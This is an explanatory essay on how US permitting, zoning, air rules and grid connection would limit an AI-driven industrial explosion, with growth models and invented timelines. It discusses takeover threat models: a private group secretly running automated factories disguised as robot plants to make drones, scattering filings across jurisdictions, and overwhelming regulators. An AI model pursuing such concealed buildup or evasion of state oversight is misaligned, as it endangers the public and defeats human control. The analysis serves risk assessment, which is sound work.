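# Permits, zoning and grid connection as limits on how fast factories can be built

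## What must be approved, built and connected before a factory can run

Anyone who wants to build a large factory in the United States or Europe needs approvals for the land, the pollution and the building, and needs a power company to connect the site to the grid. The waiting can take longer than the construction. AI forecasters have taken an interest in these procedures because some expect AI-run robots to build factories that build more factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from an Oxford institute, tentatively estimates that the stock of such robots would take about a year to double for the first time. If machines could build that quickly, how much would the law slow them, and could a small group evade it unnoticed?

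How fast factories can be built matters for who holds power as well as for economic growth. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a private group with the best AI systems might one day build enough industry to threaten a state. In one scenario, the group works in secret. A few automated factories appear to make industrial robots but actually make small military drones, and they employ no workers who might report it. In another, the group grows openly and with wide support until it could switch its plants to weapons within a few months. Davidson knew of no private group that had developed a new technology and used it to seize a country. He thought an AI-enabled power grab of any kind probably would not happen, though he called the risk real. Permit procedures matter in both scenarios because each application takes the builder time and gives an official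 a description of the plant.

### From site to first output

A hypothetical plant on a field outside an American town would make robot parts, with furnaces for metal castings and a draw of about 60 megawatts (MW) of electricity. It would go through ordinary steps, although their order varies from state to state and several overlap. In *Before you build; call IDEM to learn what permits may apply*, an older article from Indiana's environmental agency, Barron remarked that builders know about the local building permit but many do not know about the state and federal permits they also need.

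A factory first needs a site that meets the zoning rules, which the town or county uses to control how land is used and how large buildings can be. Local planners check whether the zone permits industry, then check the buildings' height, the share of the plot they cover and their distance from the boundary. If the zone does not permit a factory, the owner must ask the local government to rezone the land or apply for a conditional-use permit, which allows a particular use on stated conditions. The local government must also approve a site plan. The Kentucky Cabinet for Economic Development, a state agency that recruits industry, expects that plan to show the building's footprint, utilities, parking areas, contours and erosion control.

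A factory may not need federal environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) covers major actions by federal agencies, so it applies to a private factory built with little or no federal money only if the builder needs something else from a federal agency, such as a permit. That agency then normally leads the review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), most federal actions fall under a categorical exclusion, which means the agency has already decided that actions of that type normally do no significant harm and writes no study. If the agency is unsure, it prepares a shorter study called an environmental assessment. It must produce an environmental impact statement only if it expects significant effects. This is the fullest form of review and covers the foreseeable effects, the resources the project would irreversibly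 commit and a reasonable range of alternatives. NEPA is a procedural law, so an agency that has properly studied the damage may still approve the project, though opponents can sue over whether the study was adequate.

A factory whose furnaces pollute the air may also need a permit under the Clean Air Act, which requires the owner of a significant source of pollution to hold one before building begins. In many places a state or local air agency issues the permit under a programme approved by the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA); elsewhere EPA issues it or delegates the work. EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026), a proposed rule, gives the thresholds for a major source. Where the air meets national standards, the threshold is potential emissions of 100 tons a year of a pollutant for industries on a statutory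 list and 250 tons for all others. Officials check that a major source will use the best available control technology. Where the air fails the standards, the threshold is 100 tons or lower, and the plant must reach the lowest achievable emission rate.

Owners have a reason to stay under these thresholds, because sources below them ("minor" sources) face lighter requirements. Many minor sources are big industrial sites whose owners have agreed to cap their emissions, as Amanda Garcia of the Southern Environmental Law Center explained in Marketplace's *Proposed EPA rollbacks could nix public comment requirements for data centers* (2026). EPA has proposed ending the federal requirement that states notify the public about minor-source permits, which would let each state decide whether to tell neighbours about a plant at this stage.

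The schedule depends a good deal on what the builder may do while waiting for the air permit. Since 1978 EPA has let owners plan, order equipment, clear and grade the site and store materials on it, all at their own risk, but not lay foundations or bury pipework for the parts that pollute. EPA explained in 1996 that if companies could put "equity in the ground" first, officials would find it harder to refuse the permit. State rules can be tighter. SCDHEC, South Carolina's health and environment department, told builders to get the construction permit before any construction-related activity at the site. In May 2026 EPA proposed loosening the federal rule so that builders could build concrete pads, utility lines and some building shells before the permit arrives. National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review?* (2026) still listed this as a proposal in October.

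Kentucky's list for industrial sites also includes a construction stormwater permit and a development plan showing how the builder can avoid streams and wetlands. If the builder cannot avoid a federally protected wetland, they need a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers to fill it. Because that permit is a federal action, it can make a project subject to NEPA when it otherwise would not be.

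The building permit is narrower, and local officials check the drawings against building and fire codes. The permit is also the basis for later visits by building, fire, plumbing and electrical inspectors, according to PPG, a paint manufacturer that trains its customers on these requirements. Some cities also restrict who can do the work. NYC Department of Buildings' *Project Requirements Owner*, which covers alterations to manufacturing buildings, reserves much of the piping, electrical wiring and fuel-burning equipment for contractors with special licences, and this rule would apply even to a builder who used robots.

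Crews then put up the building, install the machines and test them. The builder applies to the local utility for power during construction or long before it. The utility's engineers, with the regional grid operator if there is one, work out whether the existing lines and substations can carry another 60 MW and what to build if they cannot.

Inspectors return near the end of construction, and if the finished building satisfies them, the local authority issues a certificate of occupancy. A checklist from the software vendor iFactory, *Regulatory Compliance Checklist for Greenfield Factories in the USA*, places this step before the owner moves staff or equipment in. The air agency must still issue an operating permit. In South Carolina, for example, the air construction permit covers installing and starting the equipment, and the owner must request an operating permit once construction is complete.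 For large sources of air pollution, the operating permit combines the limits set in earlier permits.

### Process time, physical time and the critical path

Process time is the time a builder spends waiting for a decision, study, hearing or signature, when no physical work has to happen. Physical time is the time needed to make, deliver, erect and commission buildings, machines and power lines. Zoning is almost all process time. A grid connection usually involves both, because engineers study the request and then crews build a substation. Faster robots shorten physical time but not the wait for a hearing.

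Many of the steps needed to open a factory run at the same time, so the opening date depends on the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that takes longest, rather than on the total duration of all the steps. Shortening a step outside the critical path doesn't make the factory open sooner.

Suppose zoning takes 6 months, and work on the air permit and the grid connection begins when it ends. The air permit takes 12 months. The builder may not start construction without it, and construction takes another 12 months, so the building is ready in month 30. The grid connection takes 36 months, so power arrives in month 42. The plant opens then, a year after the building is finished.

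If the government abolishes the air permit, the building is ready in month 18, but the plant still opens in month 42, when power arrives. If the permit stays and the utility instead cuts the connection time to 12 months, power arrives in month 18 and the plant opens in month 30, when the building is ready. The critical path now runs through the air permit and construction, so abolishing the permit would then save a year.

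| Invented case | Building ready | Power connected | Plant opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Month 30 | Month 42 | Month 42 |
| No air permit | Month 18 | Month 42 | Month 42 |
| Connection takes 12 months | Month 30 | Month 18 | Month 30 |
| Both changes | Month 18 | Month 18 | Month 18 |
| Starting point, all physical work twice as fast | Month 24 | Month 36 | Month 36 |

The last row also uses an invented split of the 36 months for the connection, with 24 months for study and queueing and 12 for building. If robots did all the physical work in half the time, the plant would open only 6 months earlier. Even if they could build instantly, it would open no earlier than month 30, because zoning and the connection study and queue would still take that long.

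Jenner & Block's *EPA Proposes New Definition of “Begin Actual Construction” for NSR Permitting* (2026) warns that air permitting "can become a bottleneck on the critical path". Whether it does depends partly on the grid connection. In the invented case, air permitting becomes the bottleneck only after the grid delay is resolved, but at a real plant with a quick connection it might be one from the start.

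### Generator connections and large-load connections

A factory mostly needs a large-load connection, which is permission for a big consumer, such as a factory or data centre, to draw power from the grid. Power plants and batteries need a different permission, called a generator connection, to feed power into the grid. The best-known figures on grid delays come from the interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for a grid operator to study and approve their connection. Those figures cover generators, so they do not directly measure how long a factory waits.

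Regulators have not settled how much demand makes a customer a "large load". The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, suggested a definition in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). It would cover new commercial or industrial customers that have a demand of 50 MW or more at a single site, connect at more than 69 kilovolts and do not share their connection with a power plant. An earlier federal proposal had used 20 MW, roughly the demand of 16,500 homes. CSIS's *What's at Stake in FERC's Large Load Proposal?* reports that some commenters accepted that figure, while others asked for as much as 200 or 300 MW. The imaginary plant, at 60 MW, would be a large load under some of these definitions but not others.

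Power plants and new loads also go through different procedures to connect. PJM Interconnection, which operates the grid across a region stretching from New Jersey to Illinois, puts proposed power plants in a queue and studies their effect on the grid in up to three phases. For new demand, a utility that already takes transmission service usually notifies PJM of the extra load and amends its agreement. A customer new to PJM files a request for service instead, which can end up in the same queue as the generators if PJM decides it needs a study. FERC found in June 2026 that PJM's published terms appeared unjust or discriminatory, in part because they lacked provisions on how large loads apply and how PJM studies them. The lack of a standard procedure also makes it hard to measure how long these loads wait.

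Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, has more definite rules. A large load there may need up to three studies beyond the usual ones, which the operator uses to check, among other things, whether the grid could withstand a disturbance where the load connects. Under a temporary option that FERC accepted in June 2026, a large load may draw spare grid capacity for up to seven years, subject to interruptions, while others finish the power plants and lines needed for firm service. A factory that can tolerate the interruptions doesn't have to wait for the new lines before it starts running.

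Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that FERC governs the connection of generators to the interstate grid, while the states keep authority over retail sales and the siting of power plants. PJM had planned to curtail large loads that did not come with matching new generation. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that FERC rejected most of the plan, partly because it intruded on the states' authority.

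In November 2026, PJM proposed merging its separate procedures for large loads and generators into a single one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). PJM expects to take the first applications in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026), but FERC has yet to approve the plan. Six regional operators, including PJM, have filed proposals, which cover advanced manufacturing as well as data centres. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) stresses how much the proposals differ by region, especially on cost, interruptions and whether a project must bring its own power supply.

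## The case that approvals would hold a private builder to ordinary speed

Even with instant construction, the plant in the invented case above could not open before month 30. If the owner applied to build one copy of each factory, and only after that factory had opened, the number of factories would double every 30 months and grow 16-fold in ten years. At Forethought's tentative estimate of about a year per doubling, it would grow roughly 1,000-fold in the same period. The argument that approvals would restrain a private builder depends on gaps like this, although most people who make a similar argument are thinking about the whole economy.

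### Who makes the argument

The economist Matt Clancy came closest to making this case in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu. They debated whether AI that could do most human work would make the economy grow at ten times its usual rate, or about 20% a year, for at least a decade. Besiroglu gave this a 65% chance and Clancy 10 to 20%. An economy growing at 20% a year takes almost four years to double, which is still slower than Forethought's robots. Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks", including planning permission and environmental impact assessments. He thought governments would eventually update such rules to suit advanced AI, but only through slow and messy democratic policymaking.

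Clancy thought many obstacles would add up, with regulation holding back one industry and scarce materials or missing data another. He did not claim that permits alone would be enough to hold growth back. He also allowed that some industries might grow explosively, with their products becoming cheap and making up little of GDP. If so, a private group could multiply its robot or drone factories while the economy as a whole grew modestly.

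Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a more general reason in their 2025 guide to *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that many limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI systems, so better technical design cannot remove them. They repeatedly find that AI speeds up parts of a job that were not slowing it down, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the real bottlenecks in place. They cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. In slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan listed laws and norms among the limits on how fast AI is adopted and expected AI to transform the economy over decades.

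Much of this is about how a technology spreads among many users, and Narayanan's analogy is the electrification of factories, which required firms to reorganise. A builder that owns everything from the excavators to the finished plant has no other firms to persuade, so only the part about laws and institutions applies to it. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, defend that part with a different argument, criticising writers who expect artificial general intelligence to dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

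The economist Eli Dourado applied the point to particular industries. According to *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he thinks land-use policy causes most housing problems and that regulation also holds back energy and transport projects. He expects economic stagnation to continue, however good AI models become, unless people do the political work of changing those rules. He once wrongly expected the internet to break up the estate agents' cartel.

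Manufacturers also complain about permits, but they have an interest in looser rules. The National Association of Manufacturers lobbies Congress for permitting reform and calls the federal requirements complex and often onerous. Its energy policy director, Mike Davin, said that permitting takes 80% longer in the United States than in a comparable free-market economy. He gave no source, and the figure is a ratio, so it does not show whether a factory waits for months or years. If he is right, other market economies have much shorter waits, and American legislators could choose to shorten theirs.

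Other critics of fast industrial growth raise objections that don't involve permits. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series by the researcher Damon Binder, doubted that consumers could afford the output once robots had pushed down wages. The argument from approvals would apply even to a builder with unlimited customers.

### The argument step by step

For a private builder of factories, the argument has five premises:

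1. Every new plant needs fresh consent.
2. The bodies that grant consent work at human speed, and the builder cannot speed them up.
3. Neighbours and competitors can object and sue.
4. A grid connection waits on other people's works.
5. A builder who skips consent draws attention.

If all five are true, a private builder cannot add factories much faster than officials, courts and utilities can deal with them, however fast its robots work.

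Unlike software, a factory needs new approvals each time it is copied. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI companies can put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of users almost instantly. A second factory needs its own land. The drawings may be identical, but the neighbours, streams, air quality and nearest substation are different, and the first site's approval doesn't cover them.

Clancy uses a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones to show why speeding up everything else might not help. In the model, progress requires people to complete every task on a long list. If machines take over half the tasks and finish them very quickly, the other half still take as long as before. Retraining the displaced workers and moving them to the remaining tasks puts twice as many people on each one, which halves the time the work takes.

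A factory builder can't use that remedy. Even with a million idle AI engineers, it could not assign one to the county planning office. Nor would extra staff shorten a public comment period whose length is fixed by law. Besiroglu's answer to the model is that money and effort go towards whatever is holding up growth, because solving it becomes more valuable. That means more research when the obstacle is a robot that cannot yet weld, but lobbying when it is a permit, since the builder has no right to automate an official's decision.

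Objectors add a delay that even a helpful official can't remove. Competitors of a firm whose factories keep doubling have a strong reason to use every hearing and appeal open to them. In Hyperdimensional's *The Building Company*, a short story about a firm whose robots build warehouses and homes, many municipalities block the firm altogether and even more create procedural hindrances. A short story isn't evidence that towns would behave this way, but it shows that someone imagining successful robot builders still expected local resistance.

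The builder's robots may be able to put up a substation in a week, but they need the utility's permission to connect it to the grid because the utility owns the lines. The builder could supply its own power instead. The robots in *The Building Company* run on a 1 MW nuclear microreactor during construction. The imaginary plant for robot parts needs 60 times as much power, and a private power station of that size would need its own approvals.

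If the last premise were false, the builder could ignore all the others. A large building is hard to hide from its neighbours, and a utility knows which customers draw 60 MW. But noticing a builder doesn't stop construction unless somebody acts, so this premise also assumes enforcement.

### Delay and disclosure

Approvals slow a builder down. The state also learns from the applications what the builder is doing, and it would learn this even if approval were quick. If a county approved a factory in an afternoon, it would still have a site plan, the air agency would have an estimate of emissions, and the utility would have a request for 60 MW. Together these files give the plant's location, size, owner and power demand. Faster permits therefore weaken the claim about delay but not the claim about disclosure, unless the government also stops requiring applications. EPA's proposal on minor-source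 permits is an intermediate case, because some neighbours might no longer hear about a plant but the state agency would still have the file.

*The Building Company* describes a builder that hardly waits for approvals and discloses far more than builders do today. Cameras on its robots record everything they do, and the city planning department receives a stream of data that its own AI agents can check continuously for violations. Regulators, insurers, lawyers and banks like having the record. But the city chooses its AI by price and the company by performance, so the planning department might not understand everything it receives.

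Disclosure slows a builder only if someone reads the files, realises what they mean and has the power to intervene. Copying a plant many times makes this harder, because fifty plants could involve fifty county planning offices, several state agencies and several utilities. Each would have papers only about its own part, perhaps under a different company name. An official who wanted to know how fast the whole enterprise was growing would have to collect the files and combine them.

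The files also contain more information about buildings and equipment than about intentions. An application for one of Davidson's disguised drone factories would reveal roughly how much the plant could produce, even if the owner lied about the product. In his open scenario, the public already knows about the plants, so the applications would add little beyond details of capacity. Disclosure is most useful against a builder who wants to hide how large its operations are.

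### If AI writes the applications

One objection is that AI could draft a permit application in hours. In *The Building Company*, the firm's AI agent surveys a field, simulates each step of construction 10,000 times and prepares a legal analysis worthy of an expensive law firm. It files the paperwork, and the city's agent approves it.

The process in the story is so quick because of the city's agent. The builder drafts the application, so drafting it faster doesn't shorten the process that follows. It may help indirectly, because officials have fewer reasons to send back a complete application. Otherwise, the wait shrinks only if the office changes its own methods and the law allows it. Clancy thinks people might insist that humans keep making the final decisions in politics and the legal system. Even in the story, some places require a human safety inspector on site while the robots work.

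By making applications easier to draft, AI could also lengthen the wait. Sam Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, discussed "distributed denial of service" attacks on courts and regulators with Forethought. In computer security, such an attack overwhelms a server with more requests than it can answer. Applicants could overwhelm a planning office in the same way without meaning to. If an office decides 10 applications a month and AI drafting raises the number it receives to 15, after a year it will have a backlog of 60 applications, or six months' work.

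Opponents can use the same tools to write objections and lawsuits. Narayanan and Kapoor say productivity gains from AI in legal services tend to escalate arms races between competitors, and Clancy expects something similar between political interest groups. So faster drafting removes some of the delay, but nobody can say how much until the offices that receive the drafts change too.

### If the government waives the rules

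A government could exempt the builder from approvals. Besiroglu considers this a serious possibility because the gains from advanced AI might be large enough to create powerful incentives to remove or bypass any rule in the way. Competition between countries would add to the pressure. *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a Forethought podcast episode with Binder, discusses why competition makes it hard for anyone to keep growth low. Another Forethought episode, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discusses the possibility that authoritarian regimes have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion.

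A builder can get a waiver only from a willing government, and would then depend on that government, which could set conditions, demand a share of the output or withdraw the exemption. In the United States, the builder would probably need several willing governments, because a federal agency that waives its own review leaves county zoning and state air permit requirements in place.

This argument counters the fear that a private group could outgrow everyone else without the state's cooperation, but it doesn't show that factories would multiply slowly. If a government were eager to help, a builder might grow as fast as its robots allow, and the danger would come from the government and the builder together.

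The builder might also gain enough influence to make the government willing to remove these limits. Besiroglu suggests that AI could take away most of the value of human labour and help a regime suppress protests, which would leave the people who profit from AI with a large role in writing the rules. Clancy objects that this assumes AI has already become very powerful. If permits and other bottlenecks hold AI back first, the builder may never acquire the money or influence to get rid of them. They disagree about whether the builder would gain influence before the bottlenecks held it back, and Besiroglu's view is more plausible if the builder becomes rich from software before it builds any factories.

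### Where the argument is weakest

The calculation at the start of this section was based on each factory adding only one copy every 30 months, but an owner could add more. If each factory makes one factory's worth of equipment a year, as Forethought's estimate roughly implies, it can equip two copies during a 30-month wait for approval. An owner who applies for both at once would triple the number of factories every 30 months, even if approvals took just as long. The number would then double in about 19 months and grow 81-fold in ten years, instead of 16-fold.

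The owner could shorten the delay by applying for sites years before the equipment exists, so that the approvals are ready when the machines are. Besiroglu similarly argues that, in research, engineers could launch many rocket designs at about the same time instead of one a year. Parallel applications help less if the same office has to review them. Fifty factories in one utility's territory may compete for the same engineers and the same spare capacity on the lines.

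Binder also reaches a different conclusion about regulation. His main estimate is that a self-replicating economy with free labour would double roughly every year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. A reader who shared Moorhouse's (2026) post of the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

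The argument also assumes that the rules are enforced. A rule delays only a builder who obeys it or who expects somebody to stop the work. The forum post about Dourado concludes from his view of regulation that AI may not transform the economy much until it is capable of taking over the world. A builder with that capability would have little reason to wait for a permit.

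## The case that factories could still double in about a year

An owner who applies to build two copies of a factory at once can double the number of factories in less time than one takes to open. People who expect an industrial explosion estimate how fast industry could reproduce itself if labour cost almost nothing, then count the cost of delay as one of several costs.

### Forethought's two estimates

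Davidson and his co-author, Rose Hadshar, reached Forethought's figure of about a year in two ways. One compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value for every dollar of buildings and machines they used. If all of that value were new buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build and hurrying costs more, but they consider this minor because very ambitious builders have finished in under a year. The calculation also ignores labour, which makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital. They expect robots to cost less than people and think running factories day and night would more than make up for the rest. Better management by AI might then cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to about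 a year or less. Most of the reduction therefore comes from their expectations of AI management, not from the manufacturing data.

The other calculation starts from an unrealistic scenario in which humanoid robots that can do any physical task suddenly appear. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night at twice the average worker's pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months.

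They give two reasons why the real doubling time would be longer than five months. First, the price of a robot today covers only a small part of the cost of its factory, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the builder would have to pay for new factories about ten times as fast. Second, a five-month doubling would require building new factories within weeks, when they now take one to two years. Both problems fade at a doubling time of around two years, and free AI planning might cut that to about one year.

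Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on the robot calculation. Their appendix ends with a real-world doubling time "on the order of a few years", longer than the figure of about a year in the main text. The last doubling of the world's robots took six years, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two. Neither calculation includes a wait for a permit or a grid connection, and construction time appears only as something a builder can pay to shorten.

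### Input-output tables

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses official data on the whole US economy instead of these rough ratios. An input-output table records how much each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminium. According to Binder, the economist Wassily Leontief, who developed the method in the 1930s, used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points.

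A made-up economy with one industry shows how such data can give a growth rate. The industry makes factories, and it needs $1 of factories to produce $1 of output a year. Of each dollar of output, 40 cents pays for materials and 10 cents replaces worn-out equipment. The other 50 cents becomes new factories, so the stock of factories grows at a continuously compounded rate of 0.5 a year and doubles in about 1.4 years (0.69 divided by 0.5).

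In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder does the same calculation for 398 industries at once, using tables for 2017. He looks for a mix of industries that can all grow at the same rate, g, if they reinvest everything they make:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The list x contains every industry's output. A gives the materials and services used up per dollar of output, D gives the worn-out capital that industries must replace, and B gives the buildings and machines needed per dollar of annual output. Only one mix of industries solves the equation with every output above zero, and the value of g for that mix is the fastest growth rate the economy can sustain. Economists call this the Von Neumann growth rate.

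If robots and AI worked for free and companies ran their plants as they do now, g would be 0.61 a year, a doubling time of 1.1 years. Binder also applies a coarser version of the method to 18 rich countries. Without Britain and Ireland, whose data he distrusts, the doubling times range from 1.0 year in France to 1.8 years in Germany.

Robots and AI would cost money, so Binder adds industries that make robots and run data centres. He assumes a robot body costs $30,000. Working nearly around the clock at $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. He estimates that a server with eight AI chips, which he prices at $425,000 including its share of a data centre, could replace more than a hundred workers. The number of workers is very uncertain, because plausible estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain differ by a factor of 10,000.

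If plants run around the clock, these costs lower the growth rate only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.79 a year. In Binder's earlier figures, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lowers the rate to 0.46 and raises the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. These figures don't support his later claim that such an increase would not affect growth significantly.

The table gives Binder's growth rates per year as he adds each cost to those in the rows above.

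| Added to the calculation | Plants run as now | Plants staffed around the clock | Plants run every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Dearer mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output goes to consumers | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The middle column allows for normal maintenance, and the last column is a theoretical maximum with no downtime. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between them. If that economy reinvested everything, it would double in between 9 months and 1.2 years, with lags included. The last row instead sets people's consumption using a standard economic model, which raises the doubling time in the middle column to 2.2 years. A private builder might consume very little, but it would still have to pay taxes and suppliers.

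Energy could slow growth more than metals would. Binder thinks that cheap oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold, and that burning enough coal to replace it would be disastrous for the climate. Before any lags, the rate in the middle column would fall from 0.79 a year to 0.45 if the economy ran on solar power and batteries, or to 0.50 if it ran on nuclear power. Both options require many new power stations, which need generator connections if they feed the public grid.

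In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from 4.7% of output today to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Robots would make up only 1.4%. About half of the capital in the model is buildings and other structures, which planners and building inspectors have to approve. Slow approvals would therefore matter more to this economy than to today's.

Getting to that mix takes time. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation, then only two more to double again. He also considers investors who put a fixed share of national output into an automated industry and reinvest everything it makes. Their industry would match the rest of the economy in about five years if they invested 13% of GDP, about what the United States now spends on physical capital, and in about twelve years if they invested only 0.1%. So a private group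 could start small and still become very large, provided it could keep reinvesting at these rates.

### How a lag slows growth

A lag is the delay between committing resources to a factory and getting output from it. Binder explains its effect with an economy that has only one industry. If capital yields r a year and all of that output becomes new capital after τ years, the growth rate is the g that solves

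g = r·e^(−gτ)

The factories that open today come from output of τ years ago, when the economy was e^(−gτ) times its present size. A higher growth rate g makes this fraction smaller, so g appears on both sides of the equation, which is easiest to solve by trial and error.

If r is 0.79, Binder's rate for plants staffed around the clock, and the lag is half a year, then g is 0.59. This satisfies the equation because e^(−0.295) is about 0.745, and 0.79 times 0.745 is 0.59. At that rate, the economy doubles in 1.2 years. With a lag of two years, g falls to 0.37 and the doubling time rises to 1.9 years, so quadrupling the lag lengthens the doubling time by only about 60%.

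Delays slow growth less in Binder's full calculation, because he lets structures take longer than equipment. With an equipment lag of 0.10 years, or about five weeks, growth falls from 0.70 to 0.48 a year as the lag on structures rises from three months to two years. The next table compares the doubling times. Its last column uses the one-industry equation for an invented economy whose capital yields 2 a year.

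| Lag | Everything waits, r = 0.79 | Only structures wait this long (Binder) | Everything waits, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.0 year | 1.0 year | 0.5 years |
| 6 months | 1.2 years | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |
| 1 year | 1.4 years | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 2 years | 1.9 years | 1.4 years | 1.2 years |

These figures support Binder's claim that construction delays would not prevent rapid growth. Even the slowest case in the table is much faster than the 20% annual growth that Clancy and Besiroglu debated. But the last column also supports the people who worry about bottlenecks, because a fixed delay reduces potential growth by a larger fraction as robots become more productive. When capital yields 2 a year, lengthening the lag from three months to two years more than doubles the doubling time.

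If a builder spends evenly over a year of construction, the average lag between spending and opening is six months, because the first spending comes a year before the factory opens and the last comes just before. Binder therefore halves construction times to estimate the lag. He thinks robot crews could finish a factory in three to six months, which would mean lags of two or three months. His benchmark is Tesla's Shanghai plant, which was built in 168 days. In his summary figures, he uses a more cautious six months for structures.

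By the same reasoning, how much waiting for an approval slows growth depends on when the wait comes. If a builder has bought nothing yet, waiting for a rezoning ties up little except the land. If the factory is finished but has no power, everything in it is idle. In the invented case from the start, construction took a year and the building then stood without power for another year. The average lag would be six months for the construction plus twelve for the wait, and this raises the doubling time in the one-industry model from 1.2 to 1.6 years. A builder who knew when the power would arrive could start construction a year later and avoid most of that loss.

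### The time Binder takes out

Later in his series, Binder allows production methods to change and gets much faster growth. A factory without people needs no offices, driver's cabs or payroll department. Its owner could also put up cheaper buildings that wear out sooner, since a building that lasts 30 years is worth little more than a shorter-lived one when the economy doubles every year. Some older methods would become attractive again. A 1947 steel mill used more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton, which is a good tradeoff if robots do the work.

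Binder's central estimate is now a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, so the economy would double every four to eight months. With 2017 methods and fast construction, the rate is 0.68. Removing what only humans need raises it to 0.88, and adding better management, shorter-lived capital and more robot labour brings it to between 1.28 and 1.41. Mixing in methods from earlier decades raises it further. Some of the inputs are weak. For the higher figure, the AI model Claude estimated how far owners could cut the cost of each type of equipment by making it less durable, and Binder acknowledges that those estimates are not based on empirical figures.

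To get these rates, Binder assumes that AI eliminates all regulatory and administrative time. He also shortens physical work to the fastest speeds anyone has demonstrated, leaving only limits such as the time concrete takes to harden. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out how fast machines could multiply. But the four-to-eight-month figure isn't evidence that permits wouldn't slow a builder down, because Binder leaves out the time spent waiting for them.

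Binder also leaves out equipment backlogs. A large power transformer takes about three months to make, but buyers may wait years for one because manufacturers have so many orders. He counts only the three months. An economy that had already shifted towards rapid growth would have enough transformer factories to clear the backlog.

Commenting on a forum as djbinder, he distinguishes how fast things could grow with the equipment that exists today from how fast they could grow with today's technology if the equipment were the right mix for growth. His first instalment addresses only the second question. When a reader suggested that chip production would be a bottleneck, he replied that an economy can make up for long lead times by expanding the industry concerned. A private builder starting now would have to work with the equipment that exists today. If it ordered a transformer, it would join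 the existing queue, and if it built its own transformer plant instead, that plant would also need a site, permits and power.

The effect of regulation in the model is therefore less clear than Forethought implies when it claims roughly annual doubling even under "heavy regulation". Binder's lag table is the closest check, although it doesn't separate regulatory delay from construction delay. With a two-year lag on structures, the economy doubles in 1.4 years, assuming no consumption and excluding higher mining and energy costs. If equipment also lags by two years, the doubling time in the one-industry model is 1.9 years. That growth would still be extraordinary, but it is about half as fast as annual doubling.

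A lag also can't represent a refusal. If a county rejects every application, no factory opens there, however long the builder waits. If an office approves only a fixed number of plants a year, the number of factories grows by that amount each year instead of doubling at a steady pace. Binder's equation applies to a government that eventually approves every application.

### Why slow rules might not last

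Binder accepts that regulation "will undoubtedly slow deployment", but argues that governments that kept slow rules would lose out to those that didn't. If one American state kept the robots out, builders would move to a neighbouring state, which would collect the profits. If the United States gave up the technology and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from getting the robots and AI systems it needed.

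Two countries that start with the same amount of automated industry would quickly diverge if structures took three months to become useful in one and two years in the other. At Binder's growth rates of 0.70 and 0.48 a year, the faster country would have three times as much industry after five years and nine times as much after ten. In a similar comparison in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he finds that after two years, a country that reinvests everything has twice the production of one that reinvests half. A government that cared about military power would find either gap hard to ignore.

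This is a good reason to doubt that a national government would keep a two-year procedure indefinitely if its rivals had abandoned theirs, but a weaker reason to expect quick approvals from the people who grant them. A county board that votes on a rezoning answers to the people who live near the site, and the country's industrial output is not their main concern. States already compete for factories, yet even Kentucky's recruitment agency gives builders a list of permits to obtain. A state could change its own procedures, but it couldn't repeal federal laws such as the Clean Air Act.

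Competition also takes time to work. Legislators may not act until they see a neighbour pull ahead, and Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time. The early factories would probably go through procedures similar to today's, even if later ones did not.

The argument also applies better to some builders than others. Governments would compete for a company that brought them industry and tax revenue. They would have less reason to compete for a private group that looked likely to outgrow them, and intentions that alarmed one government would probably alarm its neighbours too. Binder is probably right that some government would accept the robots, but it wouldn't necessarily accept them from such a group.

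### Where the two cases part

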